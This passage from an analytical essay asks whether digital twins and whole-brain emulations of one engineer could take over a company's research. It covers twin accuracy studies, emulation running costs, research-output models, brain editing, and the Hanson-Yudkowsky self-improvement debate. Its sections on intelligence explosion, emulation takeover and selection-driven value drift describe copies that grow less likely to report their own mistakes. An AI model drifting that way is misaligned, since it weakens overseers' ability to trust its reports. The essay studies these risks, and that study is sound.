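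Peng and colleagues, a group of social scientists mostly at Columbia University and including Olivier Toubia, set their twins a harder test. They used a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. An earlier test on this dataset had given a relative accuracy of 88 per cent, but without comparing the twins with a demographic guess. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. They put the same questions to each person's twin. If a person answers $h$, the twin answers $t$ and the scale has range $R$, then

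$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \dfrac{|h - t|}{R}$

so a twin that says 5 when the person said 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.67.

The twins averaged 0.748. A model with only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing on this measure.

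The detailed personal data did help the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 with demographics alone and 0.08 with no personal information. Correlation can rise while accuracy stays flat. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic guess might give both of them 3. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each. A correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence. The group tried newer models, different settings and a fine-tuned version, and the best of them reached only 0.23.

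The two groups disagree on whether a twin resembles its original more than it resembles the underlying model. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were based on. In the revised interview study, twins with both kinds of data matched their own person 73 per cent of the time and a generic simulation 64 per cent. Differences in the models and the questions may partly explain the disagreement. Many of Park and colleagues' questions were about attitudes, which the surveys and interviews also covered, while Peng and colleagues used a much wider mix of new tasks. I think a twin does well when the records contain something close to the question, and much less well when they don't. These two studies alone would not be enough to support that conclusion, but the results from the economic games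 are consistent with it.

None of these experiments asked a twin to do its original's job.

### What companies have tried

Some executives have already made AI doubles of themselves. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, built one from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. More than 1,000 employees can test ideas on it before bringing them to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) reports that Meta is training an AI character on Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. That report relies on four unnamed sources, according to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026).

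Other replicas are closer to Halloran's case. At a gaming media company in the Chinese province of Shandong, staff can consult an AI version of a colleague who resigned and agreed to the experiment. ECNS's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026) reports that the replica answers routine questions, organises spreadsheets, prepares slides and sends calendar invitations. A source at the company admitted it wasn't as smart as the man himself. Dagens PS's *Skapa en AI-klon* ("Create an AI clone"), a Swedish summary of a BBC report, reports that some consulting firms have built twins of their employees from meetings, documents and messages. The firms use them to cover part of someone's work during parental leave or ahead of retirement.

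These accounts come mostly from people who built or bought the doubles, and none measures how well they work. Some doubles have also failed. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings and found that students wanted to meet him instead, even though the double may have given good advice.

Meta has also tried recording ordinary staff. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company told US employees it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots. Meta wanted to improve general-purpose agents, and nobody there proposed copying particular employees. A memo quoted in iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* mentions choosing from dropdown menus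 and using keyboard shortcuts, which the company's models did poorly. Such recordings might teach a model how people in general operate a computer, but that skill is very different from Halloran's sense of which bug to look at first.

In June Meta suspended the programme after a security lapse exposed keystrokes, conversations and performance data to all its staff (OECD, *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak*, 2026). Workers had also protested (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Meta also reportedly dropped a plan to reorganise around AI and lay off thousands of people, because the AI wasn't good enough (Shanklin, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, 2026). This is a reason for caution about the company's ambitions, though it isn't evidence of whether the recordings were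 useful.

Employees can also withhold or spoil their records. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own line of work, such as negotiating a discount or handling a complaint about a manager. Software extracted the knowledge in their answers, and the participants decided whether to let others in an organisation reuse it. They were less likely to agree to reuse by an AI system than by a human professional, and many worried about losing control or being replaced. Those who agreed to AI reuse withheld their conversations more often than their finished work or written reasoning. In China, a product manager, Deng Xiaoxian, has released a tool that rewrites an employee's instructions to look professional but leave out the useful part. A company that trained a model on such files might not notice the loss for some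 time.

### What the records leave out

Even a fully cooperative Halloran could not write down everything she knows. Song and colleagues cite the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Halloran may be able to sense where the trouble lies in a slow program without being able to explain how. Fine-tuning on thousands of her fixes might recover some of this, because her work can contain patterns that she never explains. But it can't recover a failed approach that she tried in her head and never mentioned to anybody.

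An imitation also differs from the employee in how it learns. It can accumulate notes, and engineers can retrain it, but when a teammate corrects a COLLEAGUE.SKILL file, the new entry records what the teammate thinks Halloran would have done. After a year on an unfamiliar project, the real Halloran would have changed her mind about some things in ways that her old records don't determine. Researchers could test a twin or an emulation by giving it and the original employee the same new work for several months and checking whether they still made similar decisions.

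The evidence on motives is thin and mostly discouraging. The economic games are the closest test of what people do when they have to give something up, and rich personal data didn't help there. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more inclined than their originals to believe that people can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. A model could therefore write exactly like Halloran while its choices reflected tendencies it acquired in its developer's training.

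### Does research need the person?

A company might reply that it wants faster software, not a copy of Halloran's childhood, politics or generosity towards strangers. If the imitation proposes a change to a program, engineers can run the program and time it, so it doesn't matter whether Halloran would have proposed the same change. Zhou and colleagues build this idea into their tool, which lets a user load the work file without the personality file. They don't claim that the result is a faithful model of anyone.

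Some of a twin's faults would make it a better worker. For example, Peng and colleagues count it as a distortion that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where their originals made mistakes.

I think this reply is right about a large part of research, particularly work that can be checked quickly. It is weaker where the hard part is deciding what to work on, because a company may not know for months whether a choice was good. The reason to trust Halloran's next choice is that her past ones were good, and that is no reason to trust an imitation that matches only her style.

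The reply also makes Halloran less important to the scenario. Xiao Bo, a Chinese AI product manager, told ECNS that agents with different skills are like actors playing different roles with the same brain. If the underlying model supplies most of the ability, a thousand imitations of Halloran are a thousand runs of an ordinary AI system with some of her notes attached. They might still automate the company's research, but they would be de novo AI.

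The company could measure how much Halloran contributes by borrowing Peng and colleagues' design. It would keep problems she solved recently out of the records, then give them to the model with her records, with a generic guide written by several good engineers, and with neither. If the model did clearly better with her records, they would contain something worth copying. If it did equally well in all three cases, the company could leave her out without losing anything.

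## How would copies of one employee take over research?

Suppose the company has a working emulation of Ruth Halloran that can do her old job and learn new things. To take over the company's research, copies of her would have to do at least as well as the people they replaced, at a price the company could pay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes both conditions in its definition of automatable research, which requires AI to be able to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. Copies of Halloran seem much more likely to meet the performance condition than the cost condition, at least at today's prices.

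### What a copy can do that an employee can't

Halloran took more than thirty years to become as good as she is, but each copy starts with everything she knew when the company saved her state. Hanson notes that uploads in general don't need to be brought up or taught a profession. If the company lacks a chip designer, it can have one copy study chip design for two years, then save her and start a hundred more from that file. The company pays for the course once, however many copies it makes, so it can afford much longer training than it would give a human employee. Hanson suggests, however, that after a few hundred or thousand years of experience an emulated mind might go mad or stop learning well, in which case the company would have to return to an earlier saved state.

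A copy can also think faster than Halloran did, if the hardware allows it. Hanson expects the extra speed to be of limited use at first. A fast copy could read the textbooks quickly, but people learn most of a job by working with colleagues, and while her colleagues are biological she will spend much of her time waiting for them. Speed becomes more useful once copies work mainly with one another.

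Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that the company could also save its copies regularly and find the moment when Halloran works best, perhaps mid-morning after a good night's sleep. For each short job, it would start a new copy from that moment and delete her when the job is done. If the job needs preparation, one copy would do the reading first, and the company would then save her state and start the working copies from it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The method depends on the copies being willing to be deleted.

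Rough arithmetic supports "severalfold", mainly because copies could work through nights and weekends. *Book Review: Age of Em*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex about Hanson's 2016 book on emulations, quotes his estimate that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest. Someone who works for an hour therefore loses about 6 per cent and needs six minutes to recover it, so eliminating breaks would raise output by only about a tenth. The larger gain comes from longer hours. An employee typically works 40 hours a week, while hardware that always runs a rested copy could work all 168, more than four times as many. The review also describes a way to keep such workers cheerful, in which one copy goes on holiday every day and each morning the company makes a thousand duplicates of her, who remember almost continuous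 holidays, then works them for 24 hours and deletes them.

The method suits bug reports better than research. A copy who fixes one bug and disappears leaves behind the fix and perhaps a note, but anything she half-noticed about the rest of the program is lost. But starting afresh can help when progress has slowed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), teams of AI agents made less and less progress as their working sessions grew longer. A team that shared its findings and periodically discarded its sessions finished 15 per cent ahead of ordinary parallel agents on one computer-science problem.

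Shulman expects larger gains from experiments in teaching. The company could start a thousand copies from one saved state, teach them by different methods, and test them all. It would use the best performer as the starting point for the next round and delete the others. Because the copies start out identical, the company would not have to allow for differences between pupils, as ordinary studies of education do. Each round of teaching builds on the last, whereas the peak-state method raises output only once. Some methods would work only on Halloran, and others might help any emulation.

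Even identical copies will vary a little by chance, so if the company tries each method on only one copy and picks the top score, it may choose a method that scored well by luck. Trying 50 methods on 20 copies each would be better. The company also needs a test that measures the right thing, and testing how well a copy chooses research problems might take a year.

### Copied managers

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI does every job, including management. He is writing about the descendants of today's language models, and he says he doesn't mean emulations of existing people. He also gives himself only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. Still, part of his account applies to Halloran.

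Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive can't follow the work of 200,000 employees and relies on what 30,000 middle managers pass up to him. In the automated version, copies of the chief executive replace the managers, and they can review every change to the code and answer every customer as he would. The company can also copy a whole team that has worked well together and give each copy a different project. Similarly, Halloran's employer could put one copy of her in charge of choosing problems for the others. She would need very little explanation of their reports, since they all think as she does.

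Patel's firm also relies on merging, which doesn't carry over to emulations. A central model continually absorbs what its copies have learned, either from their summaries or through direct changes to its parameters. Two copies of Halloran who spend a year on different projects will have altered different synapses, and nobody knows how to combine both sets of changes in one working brain. Hanson mentions that merging might become possible once people understood the brain well enough to modify it substantially, but he thinks the era of uploads would have ended by then. Until merging is possible, the copies would have to share what they learn through reports and meetings.

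### How much would a thousand copies produce?

A simple formula gives a rough answer. Let $N$ be the number of copies and $s$ their speed relative to a human being. Their research output, in units of what one researcher would produce, is

$Y = s \, N^{\lambda}$

Speed multiplies output, because a group that works twice as fast finishes in half the time. Extra copies add less output than extra speed because parallel workers duplicate some of one another's effort, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. This puts the exponent $\lambda$ below 1, the value it would have if every new copy added as much as the first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats this effect and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements as the two things that determine the returns to software research.

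Both appear in an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it as

$\dfrac{1}{A}\dfrac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$

where $A$ is the efficiency of the technology, $E$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is positive, progress gets harder as the technology improves. The simpler formula leaves this out, so it applies only to a department's output at one moment.

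Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies at double speed, with an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.5. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, and doubling that for speed gives about 63 times the output of one researcher. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed would give 2,000 times. The company could double its output again by running the same copies twice as fast or by adding another 3,000 copies.

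The company presumably already has a research department, so it would notice an even smaller improvement. The last column of the table compares the copies with 100 human researchers as good as Halloran.

| $\lambda$ | 1,000 copies at double speed, compared with one researcher | Compared with a department of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 times | 3 times |
| 0.4 | 32 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 63 times | 6 times |
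| 0.7 | 252 times | 10 times |
| 1 (no duplication) | 2,000 times | 20 times |

Published estimates of $\lambda$ vary a lot. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research resources by labour. Forecasters of AI progress have used values such as 0.4 and 0.7.

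A value of 0.2 looks too low for a single company. It would mean that 1,000 researchers achieve only as much as one researcher working at four times normal speed, which few research directors would believe. A single employer can assign its researchers different tasks, whereas separate firms and countries may unknowingly repeat one another's work.

Copies, however, may duplicate effort more than ordinary colleagues do. Halloran was worth copying for her sense of which bug to look at first, but all 1,000 copies share that sense and will want to start with the same bug. AI agents already do something similar. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that worked on one piece of software and shared their notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them had duplicated each other's work on two features. With the first feature, neither could yet see the other's attempt. With the second, one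 agent had announced its plan, but the other would have learned of it only by rereading the right note.

Better management would reduce the waste. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. Agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than those of agents working independently. They also did better than agents that shared findings without specialised roles. The benefit of parallel work also depends on the task. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* reports that four agents in parallel beat a single agent's score by 21 per cent on one problem but gained nothing on another, which involved improving the training of a small language model.

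Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that a fixed exponent can hold for very large numbers of researchers. With any $\lambda$ above zero, the formula implies that output grows without limit as the company adds copies. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, make it and test it, probably several times over. He argues that the tools available at a given time limit how much research effort people can usefully apply at once. Replacing human researchers with AI would probably raise this limit a good deal in one step, since new instances can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training. Copies of Halloran would have much the same advantage, but the company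 could still reach the new limit, and making more copies wouldn't raise it.

### What more copies can't speed up

Researchers also have to wait for results. Suppose experiments take 30 per cent of the time on a typical project and thinking takes the rest. If the copies think 63 times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the whole project goes about 3.2 times faster. Infinitely fast copies would only raise this to 3.3.

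In AI research, most experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and the rest on final training runs. A thousand copies would compete for that computing power, and would also need chips to run on. More computers allow more experiments to run at once, but Trammell points out that some steps in each training run must wait for earlier ones. Only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten these steps.

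The copies could partly compensate by thinking harder before each experiment and choosing cheaper or more informative ones. It is an open question how far thought can replace experiments in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues know of one attempt to measure this, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, and report that it was inconclusive.

Physical experiments also need equipment. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes AI agents that research how to control robots. Larger teams found a successful method much sooner, but each agent had its own robot, and none kept its robot busy the whole time. A thousand copies of Halloran sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

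The copies would also know only what Halloran knew. Her speciality is making large computations run efficiently, and Cunningham and colleagues note that some improvements of this kind can't go far. If a program already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, perfect engineering can only double its speed. They also consider a process with two necessary parts, where AI can improve only one. Suppose half of the company's computing bill pays for work that Halloran knows how to speed up, and half for work that she doesn't understand. Even if she made the first half free, the bill would fall by only half.

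Copies could study other subjects, but they would bring the same habits of mind to all of them. Trammell makes this complaint about today's AI models, whose instances share their biases. He suggests that one Einstein working alongside one Bohr may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He expects engineers to solve the problem for AI eventually, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than human brains. That reason for optimism applies less to a company whose researchers are all copies of a human brain. The company could emulate several employees who tend to disagree with each other, but each would need a separate scan, which would be enormously expensive and possible only after the employee's death.

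### What a copy would cost to run

An informal memo posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2026 gives a detailed estimate of running costs. The author wrote it with the AI model Claude, which also wrote most of the appendices, which contain the hardware calculations. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

According to the memo, one copy would need about 20,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000, mainly to provide enough memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the model must store several numbers for each, covering its strength and how that strength is changing. Even without the weakest synapses, these numbers take up about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost roughly $40,000 an hour.

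The same machine could run Halloran at no more than about five times human speed. The model updates every neuron ten thousand times per simulated second, and all the chips have to finish one update before any can start the next. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds for each update. At five times human speed they have 20, and the neuron calculations take about 11, which leaves time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed they have only 10, which is too little for the calculations alone. Adding chips would shorten the calculations, but at a hundred times human speed a single message across the network would use up the one microsecond available.

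A thousand copies would need 20 million chips. Based on a forecast of chip production, the memo estimates that the world's stock of computing power for AI will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so the company would need half of it. This would cost the company $40 million an hour, or about $350 billion a year.

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the 1,000 copies at double speed would do as much as 4,000 human researchers of the same quality, because the square root of 4,000 is also about 63. The memo assumes that a senior knowledge worker costs $200 an hour, so 4,000 of them would cost $800,000 an hour, a fiftieth of the $40 million an hour that the copies would cost. The company wanted to copy Halloran because it can't find 4,000 engineers as good as she is, but it could hire a great many slightly worse engineers for the price of the copies.

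Running the copies at top speed would work better. Memory determines how many chips a copy needs, so by the memo's figures the same chips can run her at human speed or five times faster. At five times human speed, the 1,000 copies produce as much as 158 researchers would if none of them duplicated any work. An hour of her work then costs $8,000, which is still 40 times the human wage. Shulman's teaching experiments would be too expensive, because a one-year course for 1,000 copies would cost $350 billion at human speed or $70 billion at top speed.

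These are today's prices, and nobody can emulate Halloran today. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a copy at normal speed would cost as much as a human expert in about 15 years. Since a human emulation is probably further away than that, the running cost may not be what prevents the scenario. (Other kinds of AI would also become cheaper in the meantime. The memo estimates that 20,000 chips can already run between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading AI model.)

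In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a far lower central estimate of the processing needed to do what the brain does, $10^{15}$ operations a second. The memo's estimate for simulating the biology, even with several shortcuts, is 300 to 1,000 times higher. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second on the regular arithmetic that AI models use, and about a fifteenth as many on the irregular arithmetic of a brain simulation. On Carlsmith's figure, Halloran might need between one and 15 chips, costing $2 to $30 an hour in total. A thousand copies would cost at most $30,000 an hour, and the company could replace its whole research department and save money. Copies could be ruinously expensive or far cheaper than human researchers, depending on which estimate is closer to the truth.

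Carlsmith, however, was estimating what it takes to perform the brain's tasks by any method, given the right software, while the memo estimates what it takes to reproduce one particular brain. To reach the lower figure, engineers would have to know which biological details they could leave out, and much of the appeal of emulation was that nobody would need to understand the brain that well. Carlsmith's figure also covers only processing. Storing one byte for each of Halloran's synapses would fill the memory of more than 2,000 H100s, which would cost over $4,000 an hour. A cheap copy would therefore need much cheaper memory or a way to leave out most of her individual synapses.

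### A cheaper version of Halloran

The company might reduce the cost by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce what a larger one does, in this case the emulation. According to the memo, a lot depends on what the small model can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could record every signal that enters and leaves a region and train a network to replace it. This might be fairly quick, because an emulation would supply huge quantities of such recordings. If engineers can use only what Halloran says and does, each hour of running her emulation gives them far less training data.

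A small model distilled from Halloran's behaviour alone would be a behavioural imitation, like the ones companies build from email and chat records. Its training data would be much better, because the company could ask the emulation anything, then return to the same saved state and ask again with one detail changed. The memo's author guesses that this would capture how Halloran responds over the next few seconds at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it would capture how her beliefs develop over months or years. To show the model a year of that development, the company would have to run the emulation through a year of experience, which costs $350 million at normal speed or $70 million at top speed. That year would give the model only one example, and models usually need a great many.

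### Wages and growth

Hanson predicts that wages will fall, but a copy must still earn at least what it costs to run her. Shulman points out that copies compete for computers as well as jobs, so the price of hardware rises as wages fall, until a copy earns just enough to rent the machine she runs on.

Total wealth would grow quickly even as wages collapsed. Labour is one limit on growth, and people take decades to raise and train. Factories could make new computers, and therefore new workers, much faster. Hanson observes in his book that today's factories and machine shops can produce machines equivalent to their own in one to three months. He thinks that with further innovation the economy might double every month, week or even day, compared with about every fifteen years now. The owners of land, factories and computers would become very rich.

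Copies could push wages below what people earn now only if an hour of a copy's work cost less than an hour of a person's. Hanson's 1994 essay assumes, for illustration, that a copy needs $10^{15}$ instructions a second, which is essentially Carlsmith's figure, and $10^{15}$ bits of memory. He imagines running it at about 260 times human speed on tiny mechanical computers that nobody has built. On H100s, that much memory would take about 1,600 chips and cost over $3,000 an hour, so even Hanson's compact model of a brain would be too expensive for most work on today's hardware. On the memo's figures, a copy could not work for less than $8,000 an hour today, and costs would have to fall to between a fortieth and a two-hundredth of their present level before copies could undercut a senior engineer.

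## Could an emulation make itself more intelligent?

Ruth Halloran's copies could begin by reducing their own running costs, since her greatest skill was making large computations cheaper. If they succeeded, the company could afford more copies, or faster ones, but none of them would be more intelligent. The takeover Bostrom imagined in 2002 also requires an emulation that makes itself more intelligent.

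The copies could try to improve the computers and code that run them, or edit the emulated brain to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genes. They could also try making random changes to many copies and keeping whichever did best, or designing an AI from scratch to replace themselves.

### Better computers and better code

Speed and intelligence are separate things for Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, but he also describes how speed alone might run away. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' work, and the designers themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months:

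$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$ years

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. That is physically impossible, and the process would slow down much earlier, because a factory takes just as long to build and test a new chip when the chip's designer thinks faster.

Better code can take effect the same day. Shulman proposed a simple model of this in 2008, in a blog post that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted alongside their own. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist, and "foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Let $s$ be the total research done so far on the emulation software, $h$ the amount of hardware, and $e(s)$ the number of copies that one unit of hardware can run. If all the copies work on the software, then

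$\dfrac{ds}{dt} = h \, e(s)$

The pace of improvement depends on how much research raises efficiency. If doubling the total research doubles efficiency, both keep doubling at regular intervals. If it raises efficiency by less, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it raises efficiency by more, each doubling takes less time, until no further savings are possible. More hardware speeds up the process, and Shulman thought that a government could give a project a large share of the nation's computers at once. In his model, every extra copy is fully useful, so duplicated effort would make the real process slower.

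Hanson expects the running cost to fall by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, because the first emulation will probably include far more biological detail than it needs. After that, he expects further savings to be hard to find. If each copy needs 20,000 chips, as estimated earlier, a thousandfold saving would let a copy of Halloran run on 20.

Yudkowsky replied that cutting the cost a thousandfold without driving Halloran insane would require understanding a great deal about how her brain worked, and that the same understanding would make it possible to upgrade her. He may be right if the savings come from replacing whole circuits with simpler ones. If they come from ordinary programming tricks, or from leaving out chemistry that never mattered, the copies will be cheap and fast but only as intelligent as Halloran.

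### Editing the brain

Shulman suggests that engineers could alter the emulation to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. For example, they might imitate a stimulant by changing how the model neurons respond to dopamine, without the drug's risk to the heart. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online forum thread, suggests that engineers could make any chosen neuron fire, set the number of receptors on a cell, and change what a copy finds pleasant or painful. They could also add neurons without supplying them with blood, which a surgeon can't do. If an edit went wrong, the company could reload the saved state.

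Edits to an emulation could make it better at finding further edits, a kind of feedback that faster hardware doesn't produce. A copy of Halloran with a better memory might learn neuroscience more thoroughly than she could have and find an edit she would have missed.

The main objection is that most changes to a working brain do harm. Shulman himself expects that most of these experiments would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Yudkowsky takes self-improving AI very seriously, but he agrees with the sceptics about brains. He calls the human brain undocumented spaghetti code, meaning software so tangled that changing one part breaks others, and says it was "never designed to be upgraded".

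Hanson's 2016 email exchange with a critic, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, contains a more exact comparison. Someone given dozens of badly organised financial programs from decades ago would find it very hard to work out how to build their own financial system if they had only the machine code that the computer executes, without the readable version that programmers wrote. A scan of Halloran's brain would be like one of those programs, in that it might run perfectly without showing anyone where to improve it.

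Hanson's book *The Age of Em* therefore assumes that engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks to emulated brains. Some readers find it odd that engineers could know enough to copy a brain but not enough to improve it. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson gives the same answer as in his 1994 essay, that copying a brain requires understanding only its cells. That is consistent, but engineers might not remain ignorant of how the brain works. Researchers could record every neuron in a running emulation and repeat any experiment from the same starting point. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that such experiments would be so cheap that people would soon understand how structure produces function. They would not be cheap at first, since an hour of Halloran's work would cost $8,000.

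There is some evidence that small changes in brain structure can have large effects. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, though some of theirs are smaller. He argued that five million years of separate evolution was too short to build much complex new machinery, so a fairly modest change must have made an enormous difference. Hanson answered that the change probably mattered because it allowed humans to pass on what they learned, and that most of our power comes from the knowledge accumulated since. He argued that if a group of people with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

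Halloran's copies would start with her education and could read everything that other people had published, unlike someone alone in a forest, so a modest improvement might go further than Hanson's example suggests. But evolution changed how brains grow, while the company would be editing the fully grown brain of a 58-year-old. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore little evidence of whether such editing can work.

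### Selecting the best of many altered copies

Engineers can discover that a change works without understanding why, and evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding at all. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon accepts that the brain looks like spaghetti code but argues that engineers could try variations as evolution did.

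The company could run the selection much like Shulman's teaching experiments, but make small random changes to each of 1,000 brains instead of teaching them different lessons. After enough rounds, the best copy might be noticeably more intelligent than Halloran. That copy could then help decide which kinds of change to try, and later rounds would produce more improvement than earlier ones. Selection could therefore set off an intelligence explosion before anyone understood how the brain works.

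Engineers would have one clear advantage over evolution, since they could record every change exactly. If two copies had improved in different ways, the company could apply both sets of changes to the same saved state and see whether they worked together. But evolution has the advantage of mostly altering genes, which guide the growth of a whole brain, so the parts can develop to fit one another. A random change to an adult brain disturbs parts that have already developed together, so it is probably more likely to do damage.

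Testing would also limit the pace. A short test could eliminate the badly damaged copies. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pass, and each then spends 40 hours on harder problems. At $8,000 an hour, this would cost $32 million. A year-long test of whether they choose good research projects would cost about $7 billion and take more than two months even at five times human speed. The company would therefore be tempted to select for whatever a shorter test can measure.

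### What the test leaves out

Selection for ability can change what a mind wants, which is one form of value drift. This can happen even if nobody intends it and every measurement is accurate.

Suppose the test consists of 100 programming problems with a time limit. The original Halloran would solve 60. She is also conscientious, which the test doesn't measure. When she notices a mistake in work she has handed in, she reports it 90 per cent of the time. The table gives invented results for one round.

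| Effect of the random changes | Copies | Problems solved | Mistakes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 900 | fewer than 60 | varies |
| Nothing noticeable | 70 | 60 | 90% |
| Better reasoning | 10 | 70 | 90% |
| Less concern about mistakes | 20 | 70 | 50% |

The less conscientious copies solve more problems because they don't stop to check their answers. The company keeps all 30 copies that solved 70. On average, these copies report $(10 \times 90 + 20 \times 50) / 30 \approx 63$ per cent of their mistakes, down from 90. If the company picks one of the 30 at random to start the next round, there is a two-in-three chance that she reasons no better than Halloran and merely cares less about being wrong.

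The company could fix this by testing for conscientiousness as well, but it can't test for everything it values. The general rule, for traits that vary in the usual bell-shaped way, is that

$\text{expected shift} = r \, z$

where $z$ is how far above average the chosen copy scored, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the copies vary), and $r$ is the correlation between the score and the untested trait. The best of 100 working copies typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of only −0.2, the untested trait falls by half a standard deviation in one round. After ten rounds it would have fallen by five, if each round produced as much variation as the first. Even with no correlation at all, the trait would wander at random, typically by about three standard deviations over ten rounds.

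The company could slow this down by leaving long gaps between rounds, so that each improved copy had time to study how to prevent further drift. It could also stop after a few rounds, while the copies were only a little smarter than Halloran and still recognisably like her. Both precautions depend on rivals being equally patient. Shulman expects that firms in a sufficiently competitive market would have to adopt changes that raised productivity, even if those changes also increased the risk of insanity or altered values.

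Another problem is that each round creates hundreds of damaged versions of the same person, and a copy who runs the programme must be able to accept that. People horrified by this would refuse to take part, and they may well be the ones who would have taken the most care.

### Would one company pull far ahead?

Even if selection or editing works, the gains might be slow and widely shared. This was one of Hanson and Yudkowsky's main disagreements in 2008. Hanson expects dozens of groups to try once a 1 per cent chance of making an emulation costs less than a billion dollars. He doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead of its nearest competitor. Reducing costs would then depend on thousands of small innovations as well as a few large ones, and information about them would leak. He expects the whole economy to grow much faster, without any single firm taking it over.

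Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concludes that a few brilliant insights aren't enough, because tools also need many small improvements, which usually come from a large community of users.

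Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools never changed their users' brains. Throughout history, people have improved almost everything except the minds making the improvements. Once those minds also improve, past growth rates are a poor guide. He compares the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He calls the result of merely running more Hallorans at higher speed "more of the same but faster", so ordinary emulations don't count as recursive self-improvement by this standard.

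Hanson doubts that a loop of self-improvement is as special as it sounds, since economies are full of similar loops. Better transport, for instance, creates larger markets, which support more specialised firms, some of which improve transport. These loops rarely lead to explosive growth, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. He thinks that being able to write down a model of explosive growth is very weak evidence that it will happen.

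They also disagreed about whether the leader's advantage would grow. Yudkowsky argued that whoever has the cheapest copies can also do the cheapest research into reducing their cost. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring opportunity cost. If another firm would pay $200 an hour for a copy's work, then using that copy in-house costs its owner $200 an hour in lost income, however little it costs to run. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money it needed to catch up.

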